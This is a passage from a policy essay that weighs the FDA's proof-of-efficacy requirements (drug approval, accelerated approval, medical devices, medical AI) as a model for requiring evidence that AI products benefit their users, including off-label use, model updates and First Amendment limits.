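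Philipson says that most of the decade a drug spends in the approval process goes to effectiveness trials, on products "already proven safe." But he and Sun note in their 2007 paper that the large final trials also serve to discover rare side effects. Shortening those trials would therefore reduce what doctors know about safety as well as effectiveness, unless companies collected the same data another way.

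The report's value per product is also based on a market where new drugs have had to pass effectiveness trials for decades. Drugs that reached patients with less proof might be worth less on average. If a tenth of them did nothing, patients would lose more than a tenth of the benefit whenever a useless drug replaced one that worked.

Philipson proposes six reforms that stop short of abolishing proof of efficacy. They include comparing patients with outside data instead of a control group, letting the FDA review results for all serious diseases as they come in, and rewarding companies that report evidence after launch. Some of the reforms would save time while losing little knowledge, but others would weaken the evidence, and the $10 trillion estimate doesn't separate the two kinds.

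Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray! FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) credits the report with helping to launch the FDA's new policies that June, including the draft guidance on accepting one pivotal trial. But Prasad and Makary had announced the one-trial default in February. The group also says faster approval could save "hundreds of millions" of years of life. At $100,000 per life-year, $10 trillion to $49 trillion equals 100 million to 490 million life-years, so this may be the same estimate in different units rather than separate evidence from patients.

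These estimates of speed are little help in deciding whether a government should require proof of efficacy. The user-fee law did not change that requirement. The studies value a drug by its sales, so a useless drug that sells well counts as a benefit, and a larger one if it reaches patients sooner. They count harm only when a drug is unsafe. Peltzman tried to subtract spending on ineffective drugs in calculating a net loss from the 1962 law, but he too inferred the waste from sales.

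For AI, this evidence supports making any required test quick. It can't settle whether to require one.

### A different error rate for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, come closer to putting a price on proof itself. They ask how much risk of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept, given how deadly the disease is. In simplified form, their method chooses the trial that minimizes

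(1 − p) × α × A + p × β × R

where p is the chance that the drug works, α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes and β is the chance that a working drug fails. A is the cost to patients of approving an ineffective drug, and R is the cost of refusing one that works. The FDA normally sets α at 2.5 percent for every disease. Relaxing it lowers β, so the best value depends on A and R, which the researchers calculated from data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

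A trial that detects 90 percent of working drugs at the usual significance threshold (α) would detect more than 99 percent if α were raised to 25 percent, with the same number of patients. Among 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't, this change would lead to the approval of nine or ten more that work and 22 or 23 more that don't. This is a good trade if refusing a working drug does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

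For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 23.9 to 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than the FDA's standard. The researchers did the same for 25 of the deadliest diseases and concluded that the FDA is too conservative for some and too aggressive for others.

If only 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs worked, a 25 percent false-positive threshold would let through about 99 of them along with 225 useless ones, so more than two-thirds of the approved drugs would do nothing. A dying patient might still want to try one, but doctors would have trouble choosing among them, and insurers would pay for a lot of worthless treatment. A regulator could reduce the damage by printing the strength of the evidence on the label and requiring further trials.

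The economist Alex Tabarrok, whose essay in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls the FDA "far too conservative," thinks the model understates the case for relaxing the rules. He objects that it treats the supply of drugs as fixed, although a strict standard also leads companies to develop fewer drugs to test. That's true, but a lax standard could also encourage companies to submit weaker candidates, because more of them would be approved by luck.

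Patients' preferences could help set the threshold for approval. According to *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design*, people with a serious, fast-moving disease and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty to get access sooner, while those with a milder, chronic condition and other options may prefer to wait for better evidence.

The FDA has moved toward some of the same statistical methods. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) discusses the agency's draft guidance on methods that combine trial results with earlier information. These methods can shorten a trial or reduce the number of patients it needs, but companies must do more to justify the design beforehand. Using outside data to run a smaller trial is quite different from deciding that patients with one disease should accept ten times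 the risk of a useless drug.

A regulator could apply the same reasoning to AI by requiring less proof for a tool that helps people who have no other help, and more for one that would replace a competent professional. But it would need to estimate how much harm each mistake would do. The drug model uses decades of data about death and disability. For a tutoring program, a regulator would first have to decide how much weight to give a year of slower learning.

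## What proof of efficacy keeps off the market

Studies of drug lag and lost innovation count the good drugs that an efficacy rule delays or prevents. Judging the rule also requires an estimate of how many useless products it keeps from patients. Some of the best evidence comes from drugs that companies were already selling when the rule took effect.

### The drugs on sale before 1962

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had already cleared for safety alone. Expert panels at the National Research Council assessed the evidence between 1966 and 1969, and the FDA then acted on their findings through a program called the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). By 1984 the program covered 3,443 products. The FDA had judged 2,225 of them effective and 1,051 (about a third of those decided) not effective, and 167 were still pending.

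Peltzman, whose forecast of missing drugs made him the law's best-known critic, estimated that less than a tenth of the new drugs introduced before 1962 were ineffective. He counted new compounds, while DESI counted everything on the market, including copies and mixtures of older drugs. Upjohn's Panalba, for example, combined the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. Each could kill bacteria, but Panalba counted as ineffective because the reviewers found no good evidence that the mixture worked better than tetracycline alone.

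Suppose that companies introduce 100 new compounds, eight of which don't work, and also sell 200 copies and mixtures, 82 of which don't work. Then 8 percent of the new compounds are ineffective, but 30 percent of all the products are (90 of 300). Peltzman's figure is the right one for judging how much of the innovation was worthwhile. DESI's is closer to what a patient faced at the pharmacy, although it gives a rarely sold product the same weight as a best seller.

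DESI probably overstates how many products were useless. A product failed if nobody had adequate evidence that it worked, and a company might not pay for a trial of an old, cheap drug. The program was also slow. Upjohn went to court to keep Panalba on sale, and the FDA still hadn't ruled on some products 22 years after Congress passed the law.

### Drugs that fail their last trials

Drug companies no longer sell many untested new drugs, so the best modern evidence comes from the drugs they give up on. A company usually starts a phase 3 trial, the large final stage, only after smaller trials have gone well. In a 2016 study of 640 new drugs that had reached phase 3, Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that development of 344 had failed, 195 because the drug didn't work well enough and 59 because it wasn't safe. Most of the other failures were for commercial reasons.

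About three in ten of these promising drugs, 195 in all, fell short on efficacy, more than three times as many as fell short on safety. Requiring only proof of safety might have let many of the 195 onto the market, although some companies would have run efficacy trials anyway.

The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes products that looked promising in phase 2 and then failed in phase 3. The phase 3 trials failed to confirm efficacy in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. The agency chose these cases from a larger pool to illustrate the value of phase 3 trials, at a time when people were proposing alternatives. The cases therefore illustrate how promising products fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

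Drugs often change a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, without helping the patient. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended. But in a phase 3 trial of over 15,000 people, those who took it were 25 percent more likely than those on placebo to have a major cardiac event and 58 percent more likely to die. Eli Lilly's semagacestat lowered blood levels of amyloid-beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients who took it got worse faster than patients on placebo, and their risk of skin cancer at least doubled.

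Doctors might never have noticed torcetrapib's harm in ordinary practice. The trial's published results list 93 deaths on the drug and 59 on placebo, in groups of about 7,500. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect about one death with or without the drug. A safety trial of a few hundred people would have missed the difference too. Pfizer discovered that the drug increased deaths through a large trial it ran to show that the drug prevented heart attacks.

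Trials that measure real outcomes can also mislead when they are small. In a trial of 399 patients with bleeding in the brain, a clotting protein called recombinant factor VIIa reduced deaths and disability. A second trial, with nearly 850 patients, found less bleeding but no benefit to patients, and dangerous blood clots were more common.

The FDA approved Qutenza, a skin patch made from the substance that makes chili peppers hot, for nerve pain after shingles. The company then tested it on nerve pain caused by HIV and found significant relief in one randomized trial but not in a second, similar one. Under the FDA's 2026 draft guidance on moving to one pivotal trial, the first trial might have seemed enough for a strong application, with the shingles results as confirmatory evidence. The second trial could have been the misleading one, but without it, nobody would have known the results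 conflicted.

### Selling first and proving benefit later

Since 1992 the FDA has let some drugs for serious diseases go on sale before anyone has shown that they help patients. This accelerated approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, and the company then has to run a confirmatory trial to show a real benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff studied 46 cancer drug indications that the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that each had at least five years for a confirmatory trial, but only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63 percent to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn 22 percent, and the remaining 15 percent still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years.

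The FDA could convert more indications to regular approval than had shown a benefit because it often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. The most common was progression-free survival, the time before a cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Patients may value that time, but extending it doesn't necessarily help them live longer or feel better.

Early access still saved many years of life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how 90 accelerated cancer approvals between 2012 and 2020 affected patients and spending in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. About 179,000 patients received the drugs before the FDA converted or withdrew the approvals, or before the end of 2020. They gained 76,164 years of life in total, and Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion. The results varied greatly by type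 of cancer.

| Cancer | Patients | Life-years gained | Additional spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | $0.9 billion |
| Lung | 30,501 | 22,286 | $2.0 billion |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | $3.1 billion |
| Breast | 31,245 | 1,648 | $7.4 billion |

Three of the 90 approvals produced 68 percent of the life-years gained. Only 27 had evidence that patients lived longer, while 30 had evidence that they did not, and for 33 the evidence was unclear. A few very good products also dominate the estimated losses from delay.

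Whether the program was worth its cost depends on the value of a life-year. At $150,000, the top of the range that Naci and colleagues use, the gain is worth $11.4 billion, well below what Medicare spent. At $300,000, the highest value that Philipson and Sun consider reasonable, it is worth $22.8 billion, slightly more than the spending. Part of the spending is profit for drug companies, which is a cost to Medicare but not a loss to society. But the estimate leaves out side effects that made patients' lives worse without shortening them.

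A regulator could keep most of the gain and avoid much of the waste if it learned quickly which drugs worked, but the FDA often learned slowly. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general, covers all 278 accelerated approvals by the FDA's drug center through 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had missed their original deadline. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

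Weak drugs tend to spend longer on the market without proof than better ones do. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmation took a median of 2.3 years for cancer drugs with a high clinical benefit and 3.9 years for the others. One reason may be that a large effect shows up quickly. Another is that a company with a weak drug has little reason to hurry, since it can keep selling the drug until the trial ends.

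The FDA has defended its record by arguing that only 6 percent of products given accelerated approval at least a decade earlier were still on sale without the promised evidence, according to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*. Some of those were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which researchers can't test without an outbreak. But the figure leaves out more recent approvals, so a drug that doesn't work can be sold for nine years without being counted.

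### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over confirmatory trials. The agency can now require a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and can set enrollment targets and a completion date. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, notes that companies must report progress every six months. Congress also sped up the procedure for withdrawing a drug, according to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025).

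Starting a confirmatory trial early matters because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine (2025) explain in *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway" or Conducted with "Due Diligence" Enough* that, under the FDA's draft guidance, the agency may want the trial fully enrolled before approval if patients are likely to drop out or refuse to join afterward. It may not require an early start for a very rare disease with no good treatment.

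The FDA has been flexible about how far along a confirmatory trial must be before approval. In February 2024 it approved Amtagvi, a melanoma treatment, when the confirmatory trial had randomly assigned only five of a planned 670 patients. A month later it refused to approve Regeneron's odronextamab for two types of lymphoma because the randomized part of the confirmatory trial hadn't begun.

Companies seem to have responded. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that ten of the 11 new drugs and biologics granted accelerated approval in 2023 already had confirmatory trials under way or complete. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that cancer drugs took an average of three years to win regular approval if the trial had begun before accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began afterward. Some of that difference comes from the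 earlier trials' head start. Requiring the trial to begin first can also delay the initial approval, so patients may not learn whether a drug works the full 1.9 years sooner.

### Supplements and what buyers notice

Under a 1994 law, American companies can sell most dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal products, without proving that they work. The companies can't claim that a supplement treats a disease, but they can say that it "supports" memory or heart health. Americans spend tens of billions of dollars a year on these products.

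Popular supplements have often done poorly in large trials. In 2008 a publicly funded trial of about 3,000 older people found that ginkgo did not prevent dementia. Another, of more than 35,000 men, found that neither vitamin E nor selenium prevented prostate cancer. In 2011 the researchers reported 17 percent more prostate cancers among the men who took vitamin E alone than among those who took a placebo.

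A man who takes vitamin E can't tell whether it has prevented a cancer he would otherwise have had. Some supplements work, such as folic acid, which pregnant women take to prevent certain birth defects. Without a benefit requirement, effective and ineffective products can be sold side by side with similar promises. But prescription drugs might have avoided this even without an efficacy rule, since doctors and insurers screen them. These trials didn't depend on such a rule either, since governments paid for much of the research.

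### Medical devices

Medical devices come closer to a controlled comparison because American and European regulators long demanded different evidence for the same products. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020) uses this difference to study coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open. European rules required less testing than American rules, which called for larger clinical trials, so companies could sell new stents sooner in Europe. Patterns of use there suggested that doctors were still learning how good new stents were after the stents went on sale.

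Grennan and Town modeled the market to weigh the value of that knowledge against the losses from waiting. They found that American testing requirements came close to maximizing the total benefit to patients and companies, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Better information after release could have increased the benefit further. Their result applies to one kind of device and depends on how well the model captures doctors' choices. Still, unlike most studies of drug lag, theirs estimates the value of what doctors learn from trials.

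The FDA puts medical devices in Class I, II or III according to risk, and sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class with fewer requirements. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers compared these types with others whose rules stayed the same. After the change, companies invented more devices of the affected types, more firms entered the market, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase, and for some types they declined.

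Lawsuits may explain the decline. Full FDA approval of a Class III device shields its maker from many claims in state courts. A company that loses this protection has more reason to make its device safe.

Rogers's finding is consistent with Grennan and Town's. The FDA relaxed its rules for types of device it had watched for years, so another trial would have taught it little, whereas it knew much less about a new stent. Testing before release is most valuable when nobody is sure whether a product is good, as the release-or-test formula also implies. Rogers also measured innovation, prices and injuries, none of which would reveal a harmless but useless device.

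Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. Instead of proving efficacy directly, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The new device can then serve as the predicate for another, so after several rounds the latest device may have little in common with the original.

Kim (2026) notes in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip had six immediate predicates, which even together did not include all of its functions. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after an unusually large number of patients needed surgery to replace it.

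### Medical AI

The FDA regulates some medical AI as devices, so American law already requires certain AI products to be effective as well as safe. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Most analyze medical images or heart data. Kim counted 1,247 such devices, of which 1,195 (96 percent) came through the 510(k) route. Only 16 were in Class III, where companies normally have to provide clinical evidence.

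Kim, a legal scholar, argues that equivalence makes little sense for AI. Catheters with the same shape and material will behave alike, but training can make neural networks behave differently even when they share a design. Yet companies often use older, non-AI software as a predicate. WRDensity, which uses AI to assess breast density in scans, has a chain of predicates going back to at least 1991. A snoring analyzer and software that helps doctors assess strokes are both in Class II, although a mistake about a stroke is far more dangerous.

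Kim goes too far in saying that the 510(k) route requires no testing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists performance testing as part of the comparison with the predicate, and the FDA can ask for clinical data when it needs them. But Kim cites a 2024 study in which only 3 percent of authorized AI devices had a disclosed clinical trial. Performance tests typically measure whether software reads a scan correctly, but a correct reading may not improve anyone's health. For instance, a program might find more small tumors that would never have caused trouble.

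Even accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to another. Kim cites a review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which did worse on data from outside the set their developers had used. The drop was 5 percent or less for about half, but more than 20 percent for a few. The review drew on published research rather than a sample of authorized devices, so it doesn't show how many products on sale have this problem.

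The FDA has dealt more directly with the problem of AI changing after release. A company can submit a plan describing how it will modify its software and test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but the agency has to know beforehand roughly what they will be.

### Testing AI as if it were a doctor

Generative AI is harder to test because its possible inputs and outputs are practically endless. On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about how to evaluate such products. The FDA is considering an approach similar to the one used for doctors. Medical boards test a doctor's knowledge without testing her on every case she might see, and she then practices under supervision.

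The FDA would first place each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how far the function directs or takes action, from giving general information to treating patients on its own. The other is how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a suggestion to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, and advice on adjusting insulin would rank high. A company couldn't lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor." Higher-risk functions would need more evidence, although Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't specified how much.

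The evidence would come in two stages. The company would first run the product through benchmarks, which are standardized tests, covering up to ten areas such as medical knowledge, dose calculations, recognizing emergencies and admitting uncertainty. Sending every patient to the emergency room would count as a failure, as would sending too few. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods:

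- running the product on past patients' records
- letting it work alongside doctors while hiding its answers from them
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
- following patients in a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial

The FDA would test the finished product rather than the underlying model, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency suggests comparing the product's performance with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026).

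But a competent product may not benefit its users. Suppose a company builds an app that advises people with diabetes on their insulin doses. After the app passes the benchmarks, the company runs it on 500 real cases without showing anyone the advice. A panel of specialists then approves 94 percent of the app's answers and 90 percent of the median doctor's. The app is competent, but nobody knows whether using it improves patients' blood sugar. Some patients may misunderstand or ignore the advice, and others may already have an excellent doctor. A prospective study with a comparison group could show whether it does, but the FDA says it might not always require a prospective study.

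A high benchmark score would therefore work like a surrogate endpoint. It may well predict a benefit, particularly for patients who can't see a doctor, but someone has to check the link between the score and patients' health. FDA officials seemed to recognize this in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), where they wrote that evaluation would need to focus on patients' health outcomes.

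The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitor their products closely afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favors this. It argues that testing before release captures one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The proposed monitoring includes repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of the product's answers. These checks could reveal that a product was getting worse, but without a comparison group they couldn't show that it had ever helped patients. The FDA makes a similar tradeoff in accelerated approval, where it learned to ask for the confirmatory trial before sales began.

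None of this is policy yet. The comment period ended on October 19, and Covington thinks formal guidance could take years. In September the health department said the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. Innolitics points to a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model to talk to patients. Its medical decisions follow a fixed set of rules, which may be why the department doesn't count it.

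Many companies avoid having to prove efficacy by staying outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The agency's authority depends largely on a product's intended use, and Congress has excluded administrative software, general wellness products and some tools that advise doctors. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." The FDA doesn't currently review general-purpose chatbots either, though nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study said they had used one for their mental health.

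## How far frontier AI resembles a drug

The FDA can ask whether an insulin app works because the company selling it has to state what it is for. People ask general-purpose chatbots the same questions about insulin, and also ask them to write poems and help with tax returns, but the developers have made no specific promises about any of these uses.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make the FDA's system workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They focus on risk, especially catastrophic risk, so applying their conditions to proof of benefit is an inference. On some of the conditions, AI looks more like a drug when the question is benefit rather than risk.

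### The conditions for a working approval system

The FDA regulates an identifiable product, usually a molecule. Patients take the same molecule that the company tested, so the agency can pool evidence from thousands of patients. AI companies build many products on one model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to other software, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear rule for when the result counts as something new. This seems to mean that a benefit requirement would have to apply to finished products. For example, a trial of a tutoring app that gives pupils hints is a poor guide to an app that gives them answers, even if both use the same model.

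The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many deploy one, and Carpenter and Ezell worry that deployers lack the expertise and inside information to test for danger. Testing for benefit probably requires less inside information. A school district already has its pupils' test scores, and it can compare pupils who have an AI tutor with pupils who don't without knowing how the model works. Paying for the trial would still be a problem.

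The dangers of a frontier model are harder to measure than its benefits. Drug reviewers know that many drugs strain the liver and how to test for the damage. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a frontier model could cause a disaster, and testers tend to look for the ones they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

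That obstacle mostly disappears when a trial measures benefit. Pupils pass or fail exams and doctors make or miss diagnoses every day, so a trial of ordinary size can count the results. Anyone who claims a benefit also has to say what it is, which gives the trial its endpoint. A developer could not measure the total good a model does across all its uses, but drug companies don't have to measure that for their drugs either.

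Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, ethics boards and registration with the FDA. AI developers do much of their testing in private, so a benefit requirement would have to make them register their trials. Even drug companies don't always do the studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further.

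A safety regulator may also need to know about models still in development, because someone could steal one. A benefit requirement could exempt unreleased models, since no customer relies on them.

Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce a ban. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center owners might notice an undeclared training run. Stopping an unproven use is harder. A government could forbid a company from advertising its chatbot as a tutor, but children could still ask it for homework help.

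Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that regulators could learn how to measure AI's risks from lighter rules, such as incident reporting.

### Uses that nobody has proved

Unlike a drug, a frontier model has no indication (a specific approved use), but much drug use is off-label too. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, examined about 1.6 million American outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. In 25 percent, the patient had none of the conditions on the drug's label. Judged only by the condition the drug was prescribed for, about 44 percent were off-label. According to *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, off-label use has made up as much as 43 percent of prescriptions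 within six months of a new drug's approval.

So a law can require proof for one use and allow others without it, but the unproven uses seem to turn out worse. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) found that 73 percent of off-label use had little or no scientific support. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 patients in Quebec. There were 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment for approved uses and 21.7 for off-label uses without strong evidence. After adjustment for other differences, the rate for those off-label uses was 54 percent higher than for approved uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence did not have a clearly higher rate than approved uses. Doctors may prescribe off-label when a patient has run out of approved options, and the adjustment may not fully account for that,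 but we would expect this pattern if good evidence helps doctors choose.

Off-label prescribing is only a partial precedent for AI. When doctors prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose, they already know a lot about its doses and side effects. But proof that a model teaches algebra well is almost no evidence that it gives good legal advice. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model would also be off-label, because even if a developer proved the model's benefit for ten uses, people would use it for thousands of others.

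A doctor also decides whether a patient gets a drug off-label. The doctor may be sued if the patient is harmed, and some countries won't reimburse the prescription, as *On-Label or Off-Label?* explains. The AI Now Institute calls doctors, insurers and others a second line of defense when the regulator has not been rigorous enough, and it finds little equivalent for AI. There are partial substitutes, since hospitals and school districts screen what they buy, and a lawyer who files cases invented by a chatbot has to answer to a judge. But a person using a chatbot at home usually has nobody in that role.

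Doctors are an imperfect filter too. Blankart and Lichtenberg report that 54 percent of prescriptions went to patients with a condition that made the drug inadvisable. They also cite a British study that found such prescribing in only about four of every 1,000 patients a year, so much of the 54 percent probably comes from a broad definition. AI's lack of any such filter makes an official test more valuable, because fewer people are checking. It also makes the test less effective, because warnings on a label do little good if no professional reads them.

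### A product that keeps changing

A drug company can't alter an approved molecule and keep selling it under the same approval, but an AI company may update its model several times a year and replace it within months. Suppose an AI tutor is certified because a trial shows that it raises algebra scores by giving hints. The developer then adjusts the underlying model to please users, and the tutor starts giving full solutions. Pupils like the new version better but learn less from it, and the app keeps its certificate.

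Drug law offers a partial answer. The maker of a generic doesn't repeat the original clinical trials, because it can show that its product is chemically equivalent. An AI developer could similarly show that the updated tutor still gives hints and makes no more mistakes than the version in the trial. But no chemical test can show that two models are equivalent, so someone would have to choose which behaviors to compare. After many small updates, the product could also be very different from the one that researchers tested, as can happen with medical devices that the FDA clears by comparison with older devices.

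Updates can also improve a product. If the new tutor makes fewer mistakes, the old trial may understate its benefit, and a rule that required a new trial before the update would meanwhile keep pupils on the worse version.

### People who never chose it

The AI Now Institute points out that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who may not know about it or be able to object. A trial that looks only at the users can therefore mislead. For example, a trial of hiring software that looked only at employers would miss the effects on applicants. Trials can mislead in the same way when individuals use AI to compete with each other.

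Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and researchers choose 50 of them at random to receive an AI model that writes excellent applications. Seven of those 50 get jobs, compared with three of the other 50. The model's users are more than twice as likely to get a job as the other applicants, but only because they get jobs that the others would otherwise have gotten. If all 100 had the model, still only ten would get jobs.

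Drugs also have effects like this. Vaccines protect people who never took them, and antibiotics breed resistant bacteria that infect other patients. Researchers can measure some of these effects by assigning whole villages or hospitals to a treatment and tracking everyone in them. A bank could use AI for loan decisions in a randomly chosen half of its branches while researchers followed every applicant, including those it turned down. Such trials usually need far more people than trials that assign individuals. They also miss effects that spread beyond those groups, such as a change in the whole country's job market.

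### Who would pay for the proof

If each use needs its own proof, someone must be willing to pay for that proof. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) shows that often nobody is, even for drugs. The FDA approved metformin for diabetes in 1995, and generic versions arrived in 2002. Cancer researchers later found signs that it might work against cancer, but no company wanted to fund a trial. A company could patent the new use, but doctors would still prescribe the cheap generic, and the company could hardly sue cancer patients for taking it.

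The economists followed 990 drugs that the FDA first approved between 1985 and 2014. Companies won approval for 511 new uses of these drugs, but only 23 of those approvals, about 5 percent, came after the drug lost its protection from generic competition. Approvals of combination pills, which companies can still protect, more than doubled in the year a drug lost its protection, so research opportunities had not simply run out.

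Budish and colleagues estimate that each additional year of protection yields about 0.02 more new uses per drug. At that rate, 5 to 20 more years would have yielded 0.1 to 0.4 more new uses per drug, or 200 to 800 across about 2,000 drugs. They value each new use at $0.5 billion a year, so the missing uses would be worth $100 billion to $400 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion in present value. These totals are rough because they assume 10,000 patients a year for each use and extrapolate the small measured effect of one year to as many as 20. But the finding that new uses nearly disappear after generics arrive doesn't depend on those assumptions.

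Applying this to AI is again an inference. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers is like a drug company before generics arrive. It collects subscription fees whatever people use the model for, so it gains from proving a use that attracts customers. It would probably start with lucrative uses, such as coding, and might never get to helping adults learn to read. A downloadable model is more like metformin, since any company can offer it. If one company paid to prove that the model helped adults learn to read, its rivals could advertise the result too.

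Even if a developer kept its model proprietary, rivals might share the gain from a successful trial, because parents who heard about it might conclude that chatbots in general teach algebra well. A law could prevent this by accepting only evidence about a company's own product. Rivals would then have to repeat almost the same trial.

Doctors can at least prescribe metformin off-label. If a benefit requirement blocked every unproven use of AI, people would lose even valuable uses that no company found worth proving.

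A government could fill the gap by paying for trials directly or by offering prizes. Suppose it knows the cost of the research, c, and the value of a success, V, but not the chance of success. Budish and colleagues show that a prize of √(cV) minimizes the worst possible loss. For a $4 million trial of a use worth $400 million, the prize would be $40 million. If success was certain, the government overpays by $36 million. If the chance was just under 10 percent, no company runs the trial, and society gives up an expected gain of about $36 million.

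### Free speech

In the United States, a benefit requirement would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information regardless of its source. He adds that developers exercise constitutionally protected editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models. They think courts would probably protect what people write with a model and the algorithms that engineers discuss. They don't expect the same protection for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights instruct a machine and don't express ideas between people. In their view, courts would probably permit approval regulation, but Congress would have to authorize it by law.

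Courts have decided little about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to treat a model's output as speech, and that the case then ended in a settlement. Lyons thinks many outputs deserve protection. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, replies that recent Supreme Court decisions weaken that claim, especially when it is used to challenge rules meant to protect children.

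A case about a human therapist may matter more for a benefit requirement. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy," which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, noted a broad medical consensus that it is ineffective and harmful. But in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the ban, as applied to a counselor who only talked with her clients, restricted speech by viewpoint and had to pass the strictest legal test. *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* (Howe, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the ruling, thought a law that regulated content without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question." According to CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*, Jackson warned that speech-only therapies might become "effectively unregulatable."

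A law requiring AI therapists to prove that they help patients would probably be closer to Kagan's harder case, since it need not favor any opinion. The same requirement for all chatbots looks much weaker. The government has a powerful reason to keep a model from explaining how to build a biological weapon. But publishers can sell diet books without proving that the diets work, so the government would struggle to justify blocking a general chatbot because nobody had proved it useful.

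It is easier to defend restrictions on what a company claims when it sells a product for a particular use. Courts protect advertising less than other speech, and don't protect misleading advertising at all. But even a duty to publish trial results could be challenged in court. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment.

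### Foreign and downloadable models

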